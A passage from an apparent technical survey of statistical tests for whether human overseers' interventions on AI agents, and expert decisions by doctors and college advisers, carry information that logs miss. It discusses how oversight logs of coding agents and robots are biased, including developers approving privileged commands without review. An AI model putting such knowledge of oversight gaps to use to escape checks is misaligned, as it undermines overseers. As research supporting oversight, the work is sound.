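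The log records interruptions directly, but a language model labelled which messages were pushback. It was right on 79% of the 100 messages that people had also labelled. Its errors would increase the residuals of an intervention model trained on these labels, even if the developers were perfectly consistent.

The definition of pushback also matters. Baumann and colleagues count a message as a correction if it supplies context that the agent was missing. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, does not count adding information that the agent couldn't have had as pushback in its user study. The first definition mixes hidden cues with visible mistakes, and the second leaves out many hidden cues. A test for hidden cues would need a separate label for messages that supply information the agent lacked.

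The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study, gives some of the reasons users interrupted Claude Code. The most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, which again puts two different reasons in one category. Another 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements partway through a task. Unless the user had already hinted at the change, nobody could have predicted these from a record of the agent's work.

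Some interruptions are easy to predict from what the agent is doing. In SWE-chat, the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns was to present a finished plan and ask to start work, though this step makes up only about 0.15% of all its tool calls (individual operations such as reading a file or running a command). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) similarly reports that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action.

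A model could score well using this difference alone. Suppose a log has 1,900 permission requests and 100 plans. At these rates, users would reject 57 requests and 39 plans, for a base rate of 4.8%. A model that flagged every plan would catch 41% of the rejections with a precision of 39%, eight times the base rate. But it would not distinguish the plans users rejected from the ones they accepted, and unstated preferences probably matter most for that decision. Scoring plans and permission requests separately would expose the problem.

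Users also interrupt more often as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, even though experienced users are about twice as likely to let it run without asking for approval. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it if something goes wrong. A model trained on beginners' interruptions would therefore predict too few interruptions for the same people a year later.

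An approval may not mean that the user considered the action acceptable. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. So did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. The 65 developers who work on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action in the survey, so these lapses may bias the log rather than just add noise. A cost model trained on everyone's approvals might therefore rate a command as safer on the systems where a mistake would do the most harm.

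## Emergency doctors and a test on matched patients

The studies of drivers, robot arms and software agents measure how well a model can predict interventions. Whatever the model fails to predict could be due to private information or noise, and a record of what happened afterwards can help tell the two apart. Hospitals keep such records, and Alur and colleagues used them to try out a test called ExpertTest.

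In the study, a doctor decides whether to admit a patient to hospital, and an algorithm could make the same decision from a few recorded features. There is no agent to stop, but by analogy the doctor is the overseer, admission is the intervention, and the recorded features are the agent's observations. Anything else the doctor learns by examining or talking to the patient is a hidden cue.

### The null hypothesis

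Let X be the recorded features, D the doctor's decision and Y the outcome. The null hypothesis is that the decision and the outcome are independent given the features:

Y ⊥ D | X

In other words, if two patients have the same features, knowing which one the doctor admitted doesn't help predict which one will do badly. If it does help, the doctor's decisions contain information about outcomes that no algorithm could extract from those features.

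This differs from asking whether the decisions are predictable. If a doctor tossed a coin for each patient, the decisions would be impossible to predict, but the null hypothesis would still hold. Predictability answers the question only when X fully determines the decision, because the decision then can't add any information to X.

The hypothesis is also closely related to the condition for no hidden confounding. The two are the same if the decision has no effect on the outcome, because the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) then both equal Y.

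### Swapping decisions within pairs

ExpertTest pairs patients whose features are identical or nearly so. It then makes many copies of the data. In each copy, it swaps the two patients' decisions with probability 1/2 for each pair, leaving their features and outcomes unchanged. Finally, it compares the loss, which is the number of wrong decisions, on the real data with the loss on each copy. Admission is right if the patient has an adverse outcome, and discharge is right if not.

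Under the null hypothesis, the doctor was equally likely to make the two decisions the other way round, so the real data should look like a shuffled copy. If the real loss is lower than the loss on nearly all the copies, the doctor probably had information that distinguished the two patients. The p-value is the share of copies with a loss at least as low as the real one.

Consider four pairs of patients with identical features:

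| Pair | Decisions | Adverse outcome? | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admit, discharge | Yes, no | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Admit, discharge | Yes, no | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Admit, admit | Yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Admit, discharge | No, no | 1 | 1 |

The real data contain two wrong decisions. There are 16 equally likely combinations of swaps, and swapping pair 3 or 4 doesn't change the total. The total stays at two in the four combinations that leave pairs 1 and 2 alone, rises to four in the eight that swap one of them, and rises to six in the four that swap both. The p-value is therefore 4/16 = 0.25, which is weak evidence even though the doctor was right in both pairs that could have shown a difference.

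A pair is informative only if both the decisions and the outcomes differ. When n informative pairs all favour the doctor, the p-value is 1/2ⁿ, so getting below 0.05 takes at least five such pairs.

### Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

The study covers 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The features are the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. They include two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, and whether the patient has fainted or has liver disease. The score sorts measurements such as blood pressure into a few ranges, so patients can match exactly.

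ExpertTest found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine features. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair raised the loss in 42 pairs and lowered it in 2, which gave a p-value below 0.001. The other 956 pairs were uninformative, in many cases because the doctors had admitted both patients.

The p-value understates the strength of this result, because a shuffling test can't measure probabilities much smaller than one divided by the number of shuffles. If each of the 44 informative pairs were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 42 favouring the doctors would be about 6 in 100 billion, which is too small for luck to be a plausible explanation.

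The definition of an adverse outcome can also make doctors appear to have extra information when they don't. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), which analyses the same patients, defines it as an urgent procedure in hospital to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. Suppose two patients have the same moderate bleed, and the doctor admits one of them at random. If the admitted patient has the procedure and the other recovers at home, the pair counts in the doctor's favour, although the doctor knew nothing extra.

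The researchers argue that this problem is limited in their data. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs the procedure, and readmission records reveal many of the discharged patients who got worse. The readmission criterion also works against the doctors, since it can apply only to patients they sent home. These arguments make private information the more likely explanation for most of the 42 pairs, but some could still come from procedures on patients who would have recovered without them.

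The result also doesn't show which cue the doctors used. They may have noticed how a patient looked, or read something in the medical record that isn't one of the nine features. If the cue was in the record, a better algorithm could use it without any new measurement, much as a driving policy could use the camera images when the logged state is missing a vehicle.

### Less accurate but better informed

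The same doctors were much less accurate than a simple rule based on the score. The table compares them with rules that admit everyone whose score is above a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted, and specificity is the share of the other patients who were sent home.

| | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
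| Doctors | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Score above 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Score above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Score above 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Score above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. Out of 100 patients, the doctors would admit about 44 who didn't need it and send home fewer than one who did. If they followed the rule with a threshold of 7, they would admit only about 9 unnecessarily but send home 11 who needed care. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, but doctors clearly don't. The comparable rule at the doctors' sensitivity of 0.99 is to admit patients who score above 0, and the doctors do slightly better than that.

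Someone can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information it lacks. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them will have an adverse outcome. An algorithm that sees only the records must treat them all alike, and if it sends everyone home, it is right 70 times. A cautious doctor sends home 20, all of whom recover, and admits the other 80, including the 30 with adverse outcomes. The doctor is right only 50 times, but the risk is 0% among the patients sent home and 37.5% among those admitted. An algorithm given the doctor's decision as an extra input could use this difference.

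Child protection workers in a field experiment also seem to have had information that an algorithm lacked. *Better Together?* (2025) found that outcomes improved when the workers had access to a risk score, although they didn't direct more investigations towards children with higher scores. They used other information to complement the score. An analyst who measured only how closely the workers followed the score might have concluded that it was useless.

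However, extra information doesn't always change the best decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object to audits such as ExpertTest for this reason in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. Suppose a missed adverse outcome is nine times as bad as an unnecessary admission, so admission is better whenever the risk is above 10%. If the record puts a patient's risk at 30%, and the doctor's opinion would move it to either 20% or 40%, the hospital should admit the patient in both cases, so the opinion improves the prediction without changing the decision.

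The same opinion is useful near the threshold. Suppose a patient's recorded risk is 8%, and the doctor's opinion has a 1 in 4 chance of raising it to 20% and a 3 in 4 chance of lowering it to 4%. The hospital would discharge the patient on the record alone. At a risk of 20%, discharge has an expected loss of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, measured in unnecessary admissions, compared with 0.8 for admission, so switching to admission reduces the expected loss by 1. The doctor's opinion leads to this switch a quarter of the time, so the value of asking is 0.25. Shah and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the value of consulting a person always equals the expected reduction in loss from such switches.

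They also measured this value for five radiologists, each judging 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When both kinds of error counted equally, consulting a radiologist tended to be worth more on the X-rays where they improved the prediction more. The correlation averaged 0.48 and was positive for all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When missing a condition counted five times as much as a false alarm, the correlation averaged −0.05. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss, consulting the radiologist had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 combinations.

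The objection applies to decisions about when to consult a person, but hidden cues can still cause harm in training data. An engineer who estimates a robot's collision rate from moments when the overseer let it continue will get the wrong rate, even if no single decision would change.

### When no two cases match

ExpertTest guarantees a limit on false alarms. The chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most the chosen significance level plus two allowances, a small one for the limited number of shuffles and another for imperfect matches. The second allowance is zero if the patients in each pair match exactly. Otherwise, it grows with the number of pairs and with how differently the doctor would treat the two patients in a pair based on their recorded features.

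Imperfect matches cause false alarms because the recorded features affect both the decision and the outcome. Suppose a patient with very low blood pressure is matched to one whose blood pressure is nearly normal, because no closer match exists. A doctor who knows only the recorded values will tend to admit the first patient, who is also more likely to do badly. Swapping their decisions will usually raise the loss, which looks like evidence that the doctor had private information. When Alur and colleagues simulated data with poor matches, the false alarm rate reached 100%.

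Even the bleeding patients were barely simple enough to match exactly. In the 2024 analysis, a random sample of 2,893 of them fell into 669 groups with identical features, most with only a handful of patients. Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible groups, so 20 features allow more than a million. An agent's camera image has thousands of pixels, and its history may include hundreds of images, so two moments in a log will almost never match. Choosing the most similar images doesn't solve this, because two pictures of an aisle may differ only in the few pixels that show a hand at the edge of a shelf.

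The later work by the same researchers replaces identical cases with cases that a given class of models can't tell apart. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call a group S indistinguishable, up to a tolerance α, if every model f in the class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Within such a group, every model in the class is at most weakly related to the outcome. The analyst then calculates the covariance between the human decision and the outcome in each group. For models with yes-or-no outputs, the paper proves that this covariance can't exceed √(α/2) if some model in the class accounts for everything the decision reveals about the outcome. With α = 0.005, the limit is 0.05, so a covariance of 0.08 would show that the person's decision contained information about the outcome that no model in the class fully captured.

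The 2024 analysis of the bleeding patients used decision trees with at most three levels, which sorted the patients into seven groups. The doctors' decisions still contained information that the trees could not provide. The larger groups make the test far more practical but weaken its conclusion, because the doctors may have had private information or may have combined the recorded features in a way too complicated for a small tree.

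An experiment with chest X-rays illustrates the difference. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* compares radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 images. The radiologists were no more accurate overall, but they could partly separate true from false positives among the 148 images (29.6%) that every algorithm marked as positive. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients in this group who did not have a collapsed lung and recognised 84.0% of those who did.

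These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they can't have had a hidden cue. They used information in the image that the algorithms' yes-or-no answers failed to reflect. The majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the true diagnosis, so part of the advantage may come from habits that radiologists share.

### Multiplying the residuals

Another way to avoid matching is to use two prediction models. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a test that needs only a model of each variable. In the notation for interventions, f̂(O) is the intervention model's predicted probability and ĝ(O) is the outcome predicted from the same observations. For each moment i in the log, the analyst multiplies the two residuals:

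Rᵢ = (Iᵢ − f̂(Oᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − ĝ(Oᵢ))

The test statistic, called the generalised covariance measure, is the average product divided by its standard error:

T = √n × mean(R) / SD(R)

If surprising interventions tend to occur with surprisingly bad outcomes, most of the large products are positive and T is large. If the intervention and the outcome are independent given O, and both models are good enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is then significant at the 5% level.

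The test separates the two warehouse overseers, whose interventions are equally unpredictable. Suppose a ceiling camera covers both sides of the shelf, and a reviewer uses its footage to work out whether the robot would have hit somebody if nobody had stopped it. As before, the probability of a hit is 50% with a shout and 1% without one, or 5.9% overall. For overseer A, who hears the shouts, the average product is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.5 − 0.01) = 0.035. The standard deviation of the products is 0.164, so a log of 400 moments would give a T of about 4.3. For overseer B, who can't hear the shouts, the average product is 0 and T would usually stay between −2 and 2.

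The models don't have to be perfect. Shah and Peters show that T behaves properly if the product of the two models' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, along with some milder conditions. These errors measure the distance from the true conditional averages, so they don't include noise. With 10,000 moments, the product should be well below 0.0001, as it would be if each model's typical error were well below 0.1. A very accurate model of one variable can partly make up for a poor model of the other. Problems arise when both models miss the same pattern. For example, if neither model captures that a fast robot is more likely both to be stopped and to collide, speed will create a correlation between the residuals.

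Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Shah and Peters prove that if the conditioning variable is continuous, a test that limits false alarms to 5% in every case where conditional independence holds has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given violation, no matter how large the violation is or how much data the analyst has.

The proof works because a continuous measurement can hide information in its last digits. For example, a temperature sensor might read 21.4000001 when somebody shouts and 21.4000000 when nobody does. The overseer's decisions would then be independent of the danger given the exact reading, because the reading shows whether somebody shouted. But the data would look almost the same as data from a sensor that carries no information about shouts. A test can't rule out every such code without also losing the ability to detect real hidden cues. Analysts therefore have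 to assume that the relevant patterns in O are simple enough for their models to learn.

The theorem doesn't apply when features take only a few values, because an analyst can then test for ordinary independence within each group of identical cases. ExpertTest could therefore work on the bleeding patients without such an assumption.

The generalised covariance measure can also miss a dependence, because it uses the average covariance over all observations. Suppose surprising stops are associated with more danger in the aisles but less danger on the loading ramp, where the overseer mostly stops the robot to let colleagues take photographs. If the two effects are equally large, they cancel and T stays near zero. Shah and Peters describe a version that calculates several statistics and uses the largest, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. An analyst could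 use it to test the aisles and the ramp separately.

### Choosing an outcome for an agent's log

Both tests can run on a log of interventions, with O in place of the medical record and I in place of the admission decision. ExpertTest suits agents whose observations take a small number of values, and the residual product suits agents that observe images or long histories. Choosing Y is the hard part. It should reflect whether there was a good reason to intervene, and the intervention must not be able to change it.

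| Agent | Possible outcome |
|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Whether a separate camera showed somebody in its path |
| Car | Whether another vehicle braked hard or pulled out in the next three seconds |
| Robot arm | Whether an extra force sensor detected the object slipping just before the takeover |
| Coding agent | Whether the proposed edit breaks the program when someone runs it in a separate copy |

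Each choice has weaknesses. Another driver may react to the takeover itself, and an edit the user didn't want can still pass every test. Software has an advantage because an engineer can copy the whole environment and see what the blocked action would have done. Hindsight labels like those in SWE-Intervene could also serve as Y, if the log records developers' real interruptions as I. A researcher could then check whether developers stepped in more often when the agent was about to cause a problem that its own record didn't reveal.

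The obvious outcome, whether a collision happened, would give misleading results. If a stop always prevents a collision, the average product of the residuals is negative for both warehouse overseers, at −0.002 for A and −0.009 for B. The generalised covariance measure would eventually flag both of them, and B more readily, although B has no private information. ExpertTest would count every stop without a collision as a mistake, so a shuffled log would tend to have a lower loss than the real one, and the test would miss A's knowledge of the shouts. Sometimes the only recorded outcome is one that the person was trying to change. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to college advisers, for whom this was the case.

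## College advisers whose actions change the outcome

When an intervention prevents a catastrophe, the catastrophe is not recorded. Suppose a safety driver sees a lorry start to pull out and brakes before the automated car reacts. The log shows a takeover and no collision, so a test that treats takeovers as predictions of a collision would count this takeover as a mistake.

Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, has estimated how many contacts its human operators prevented by taking over from the automation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact between the company's cars and anything else over 6.1 million miles near Phoenix, 18 in all. The researchers then simulated what would have happened after each takeover if the operator had left the automation on, and found another 29 contacts, bringing the total to 47. For more than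 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation showed no contact. The simulations also assume a single predicted reaction from each other road user, and the paper calls them "informative, but not definitive".

In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) notes that people whose decisions turn out badly can always argue that the alternative would have been worse, and observation can't show whether they are right. He then asks whether a long record can reveal which of two people is better informed when one decides and the other only recommends. A scoring rule can do this if they choose at the same time and both try to win the test. But when there are two options, no such rule can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, because the person deciding is now trying to score well.

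ExpertTest, the test used on emergency doctors, was designed for predictions. It doesn't account for cases where a prediction leads to a decision that affects the outcome, which Alur and colleagues list as an important limitation. Schechtman and colleagues worked out what the test can and can't show in those cases, then applied it to college advisers.

### When an action counts as expert

One adviser in the study learned that a student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, and planned a schedule with classrooms close together. By analogy with the earlier cases, the adviser is the overseer and the advice is the intervention. The university's records, X, replace the agent's observations, and the medical condition is a hidden cue, U. A is 1 if the adviser takes a particular action, and Y is 1 if the student does well.

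Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted if it meets three conditions. For a student with record x and hidden context u, they are:

- **Effective:** P(Y = 1 | set A = 1, x, u) > P(Y = 1 | set A = 0, x, u)
- **Targeted:** P(A = 1 | set U = u, x) > P(A = 1 | set U = 1 − u, x)
- **Heterogeneous:** setting A to 1 instead of 0 raises P(Y = 1) by more when U = u than when U = 1 − u

The compact schedule must improve the student's chances, and the adviser must be more likely to offer it because of the condition. The schedule must also help this student more than it would help someone who can easily walk across campus.

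Whether an action counts as targeted depends on how much detail the log records about it. If A only means "recommended a schedule" and the adviser does this for everyone, the action doesn't count as targeted, even if each schedule reflects something the student said in private. A robot log that records only whether a person took over has the same problem, because it omits how they then moved the arm.

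### Three explanations for one record

Suppose a group of students have identical records. On average, the adviser acts for six of every eight, and five of those six do well. The two students the adviser does not act for do badly. At least three explanations fit these results.

In one example, four of the eight students have a problem that comes up only in conversation. The adviser always acts for these students, and the action always works. For the other four, the adviser acts half the time, and the action works half the time. No student does well without help. The adviser's actions meet all three conditions when the problem is present.

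Alternatively, the adviser might choose six students at random, without using a hidden cue, and the action might work for five of them. Or the action might do nothing. In that case, five students would have done well anyway, and the adviser recognises their motivation and acts for all five, plus one of the other three.

| Out of eight students, on average | Action and hidden cue both matter | Only the action matters | Only the hidden cue matters |
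|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser acts, student does well | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adviser acts, student does badly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adviser doesn't act, student does badly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Would do well if the adviser acted for everyone | 6 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Would do well if the adviser acted for nobody | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first two columns of numbers show the two models from Schechtman and colleagues' impossibility proof, with its free parameter set to 0.5. Both models produce the same distribution of actions and outcomes, but only one contains expertly targeted actions, so no test that uses only X, A and Y can tell them apart.

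If actions and outcomes are dependent given the records, the test still shows at least that the action changes the outcome for at least one student, or that hidden context influences the adviser, or both. It doesn't show that both happen with the same student, or that the action does more good than harm.

### Why help can go with bad outcomes

Suppose 100 students have the same record, and 20 of them have a family emergency that the record doesn't show. Without help, 40% of the 20 would do well, compared with 70% of the other 80. An adviser finds out about the emergencies and helps all 20, which raises their success rate to 60%. In the log, 60% of the students who got help did well, compared with 70% of those who got no help, so the help looks harmful even though it raised the 20 students' chances by 20 percentage points.

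The same thing can happen with drivers who take over only at the most dangerous moments. More collisions may follow their takeovers than quiet stretches of automated driving, even if every takeover reduced the risk. A cost model trained on those outcomes might predict that human control increases the risk.

If the adviser's help were slightly better and raised the success rate to 70%, the association would disappear, and the test would find nothing even though the adviser used private information effectively. Schechtman and colleagues rule this out by assuming causal faithfulness, a standard assumption that effects don't cancel exactly, and they consider exact cancellation quite rare. But an adviser who tries to bring struggling students level with their classmates is aiming for something close to it, and the test can't distinguish a small difference from none in a small dataset.

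Because help can accompany good or bad outcomes, the researchers ran two versions of the test. The first tests whether an action predicts a good outcome, and the second replaces A with 1 − A to test whether the action predicts a bad one.

### The Georgia State analysis

The data come from a randomised trial of a Georgia State University advising programme that gave some students specially trained advisers and an early-warning system. The analysis covers 424 students in the programme and 3,507 meetings over four years. After each meeting, advisers used a checklist to record any of 20 types of intervention, such as telling the student to correct their schedule or see a counsellor.

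For each term, the researchers paired students with similar records and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs, as in the hospital study. They tested whether each type of intervention was related to a grade average of at least 3.5 that term and, separately, to returning the next term. Testing 20 types in two directions gave 40 hypotheses for each outcome, so one or two p-values would fall below 0.05 even if advisers' actions were unrelated to the outcomes.

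To allow for this, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 40, the next by 40/2, the next by 40/3 and so on, then lowers any result that exceeds a later one to match it. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so a type that stands out alone can't have a corrected p-value below 40/1,001, or about 0.04.

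Five types were significant. The last column counts the informative pairs that fit the reported direction and those that went against it.

| Intervention | Associated with | Adjusted p-value | Times used | Pairs for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop degree planner | High grades | 0.040 | 1,810 | 70, 41 |
| Schedule an appointment | Lower grades | 0.040 | 1,035 | 76, 45 |
| Correct schedule | Lower grades | 0.050 | 503 | 55, 32 |
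| Progression issues | Lower grades | 0.050 | 666 | 63, 35 |
| Recommended schedule | Returning next term | 0.040 | 1,601 | 24, 8 |

The result for returning depends on only 32 pairs. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 24 going in the reported direction would be 0.0035, or 0.14 after multiplying by 40. The published figure is lower because it depends on which shuffles came up and on how the test treats shuffles that tie with the real data.

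The findings also vary with the choice of students and cut-offs. Adding students whose transfer status was unknown removed two types from the list: correcting a schedule and progression issues. Leaving out the students of one adviser, who had used only half the checklist, raised the p-value for recommending a schedule to 0.16, although the paper describes the results as unchanged. The degree planner was significant with a grade threshold of 3.5 but not with 3.0 or 3.75. Telling a student to schedule an appointment was the only action that remained significant in all of the paper's checks on its grade results.

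The matching uses facts from enrolment, so mostly the same students are paired each term. If one student always gets high grades and happens to have an adviser who always fills in the degree planner, that coincidence can count up to eight times. The test shuffles each term separately, as if the terms were independent, so its p-values are probably too small.

### What counts as hidden

The records used for matching include age, high-school grades, test scores and expected family contribution, but nothing that happened after enrolment. Georgia State had each student's grades and credits from every term, but the researchers left them out because the test isn't designed for such data. Suppose an adviser warns a student who failed a course last term, and the student then gets poor grades again. Under the test, this would count as evidence that the adviser had information beyond the matching records,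 even though the failed course is in the university's database.

This is the same problem as testing robot supervisors against only the current frame. Advisers could see the advising software's prediction of how much support each student needed, so the software's log might have contained the reason for the action. The researchers didn't have those predictions, so an adviser who just followed the predictions could appear to have private knowledge.

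Another difficulty is that the grade average covers the same term as the advice. An adviser may have stepped in because of a failed exam that already counted towards the average, in which case part of the outcome came before the intervention.

### The two-thirds estimate

Schechtman and colleagues estimate that 67% of the advisers' interventions were potentially expertly targeted. They counted every use of the five significant types, which made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions. In a November 2025 conference abstract, they describe two out of three as "plausibly" expertly targeted.

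The test gives one result for each type of action, not for each act. The degree planner was significant because 70 pairs fitted the pattern and 41 went against it, a surplus of 29 among 800 pairs. The estimate counts all 1,810 uses of the planner, but many of them could have been routine without changing the test result. Counting only the type that passed every check would reduce the share to 12%, but this would still measure the size of a category, not how often an adviser acted on a hidden cue.

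The estimate could also miss rare expert actions, because the test can hardly detect them. Advisers referred students to disability services only twice, and neither case produced an informative pair. Such a referral probably depends on something the student said in private, so it may be a better example of hidden information than most of the 5,615. If only one type of action stood out, it would need at least ten informative pairs, all in the same direction, to reach an adjusted p-value below 0.05. Emergency stops would be just as hard to test on a robot that rarely needs them.

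The researchers also looked for links between first-year interventions and whether students were still enrolled or had graduated after four years. They found none, and the lowest adjusted p-value was 0.24. They suggest that a first-year meeting is unlikely to contain a detectable signal about events three years later. However, this analysis used only 100 pairs, compared with 700 or 800 for the term-by-term tests, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

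### Requests for help and the advisers' notes

Advisers could add a written note to each meeting, and the researchers read these notes to look for reasons for the significant interventions. The notes make it much more plausible that advisers used private information, because they mention unstable housing, pressure from a parent and plans to transfer to another university. In 81 cases, the adviser explicitly tailored a recommended schedule to the student's situation.

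One of the results may also have a less impressive explanation. The notes give a reason for recommending a schedule 243 times, and every time it is that the student had asked. A student who asks about next term's courses probably already intends to come back. Schechtman and colleagues call this nuisance confounding, because answering a request takes little expertise. But for a system trained on the log, it is ordinary hidden confounding, and the system could learn that sending every student a schedule will keep them enrolled.

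It is hard to know how common such requests were. According to Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (2023), the independent evaluation of the trial, students at Georgia State each started fewer than one contact on average over four years, while more than 20 per student began in other ways. But students may often have asked for a schedule during a meeting. Advisers may also have been more likely to record a request than a reason of their own.

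Advisers explained the most common intervention, using the degree planner, least often. Only six of the 484 notes about meetings in which they ticked it give a reason. When advisers told a student to schedule an appointment, the reason they gave most often was low engagement (109 mentions), typically because the student had missed a meeting or never booked one. An appointment system could record this, so the most robust statistical result may reflect a cue that the university could easily give to an algorithm.

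Even a clear note shows only what an adviser chose to write, not whether the advice worked. The comparison with other types of intervention is also mixed. Notes about financial problems are mostly about unpaid bills and similar administrative obstacles, which fits the lack of a significant result for that type. But advice to adjust the balance of courses wasn't significant either, even though advisers gave much the same reasons for it as for correcting a schedule. The researchers suspect that advisers used the labels inconsistently.

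The trial provides better evidence that the programme as a whole helped at Georgia State. Ithaka S+R found that 68% of students in the programme graduated within six years, compared with 61% of the control group (p = 0.018). Across all 11 universities in the trial, the programme had no significant effect, although Georgia State was the only one to continue it for six years. The trial assigned students to the programme at random, but advisers still chose what to do in each meeting. The gain at Georgia State could have come from the early warnings, more frequent contact or what advisers learned in conversation. To separate these, a trial would have to randomise whether advisers gave individual pieces of advice.

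## Randomising whether an intended action is carried out

An ordinary log can't separate what an overseer knew from what the intervention did, because an overseer who decides to intervene then does so. In an experiment that separates the two, the overseer commits to a decision, a computer records it, and a random draw determines whether the intervention goes ahead.

Let I* be the intervention the overseer intended and I what actually happened. The analyst tests whether

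Y ⊥ I* | O, I

If this fails, the outcome depends on the intention among moments with the same observations and executed action. The action can't explain the difference, so the intention must carry information that O lacks. Unlike in the earlier tests, the outcome can be something the intervention changes, such as a collision.

Suppose a random draw sometimes overrode the decisions of the two warehouse overseers. If the robot drove on when overseer A had intended to stop it, it would hit somebody 25.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% when A had intended to let it continue. For overseer B, who can't hear the shouts, the rate would be 5.9% in both cases.

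The same experiment would show which of the three explanations is correct in the example of the eight students, where all three produced identical records. The table gives the share of students who would do well.

| | Action and hidden cue both matter | Only the action matters | Only the hidden cue matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser meant to act and did | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Adviser meant to act but didn't | 0% | 0% | 83% |
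| Adviser didn't mean to act but did | 50% | 83% | 0% |
| Adviser didn't mean to act and didn't | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A log contains only the top and bottom rows, which are the same for all three explanations. The middle rows exist only if something overrides the adviser, and they differ in every column.

### The casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate the idea with a dishonest casino. It has two slot machines, whose lights blink half the time, and half of its gamblers are drunk. Sober gamblers play machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they are blinking, while drunk gamblers do the opposite. The gamblers don't know they have this habit, but the casino does, and its machines can sense who is drunk. It sets these chances of winning:

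| | Sober, lights off | Sober, blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10 (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 (chosen) |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 (chosen) | 0.20 (chosen) | 0.40 |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors assign random gamblers to random machines and find that machine 1 pays out (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 30% of the time, and that machine 2 has the same rate. The casino passes the inspection, although gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15% of the time on either machine.

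A gambler's own intention is a reason to prefer one machine, although neither average is. Someone about to play machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. Across these two cases, machine 1 pays 0.15 on average and machine 2 pays (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45. For someone about to play machine 2, these payouts are reversed. Gamblers should therefore play the machine they did not intend to play, even if they don't know why this works.

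With only two options, an analyst who has both a log and an ordinary randomised trial can calculate the win rate for each intention without recording what people intended. Half of the people whom the inspectors sent to machine 1 would have chosen it anyway, and such people win 15% of the time in the log. The overall win rate on machine 1 in the trial is 30%, so the other half, who would have chosen the other machine, must win 45% of the time. This calculation requires the log and the trial to cover the same kind of people, and it doesn't generally work with three or more options.

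The two averages can also rank the machines differently. With another set of payouts in the paper, machine 1 has the higher average in the log (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 has the higher average in the trial (0.375 against 0.35). The best strategy is again to go against the intention, which pays 0.45 on average.

Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 plays in the original casino. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for learning which option pays best, won about 150 fewer times than a player who knew everything. The shortfall dropped to 11 when the algorithm also received the gambler's intention, and to about 1 when it started with data from the log as well.

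The casino is contrived so that intentions are always wrong, whereas an overseer's intentions are usually sensible. The experiment works in both cases because it measures whether the intention is informative, not whether it is good.

### Human input for an agent that knows its environment

*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that an agent can still need its overseer after it has learned how its environment works. In the paper's example, a physician who knows a patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth decides at each visit whether to give the patient a drug. An agent that could replace the physician knows exactly how treatment affects health, but for privacy reasons it observes only the corticosteroid level.

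Averaged over mood and wealth, the chances of a good health score at a visit are:

| | Low corticosteroid | High corticosteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone, or treat nobody | 55% | 45% |
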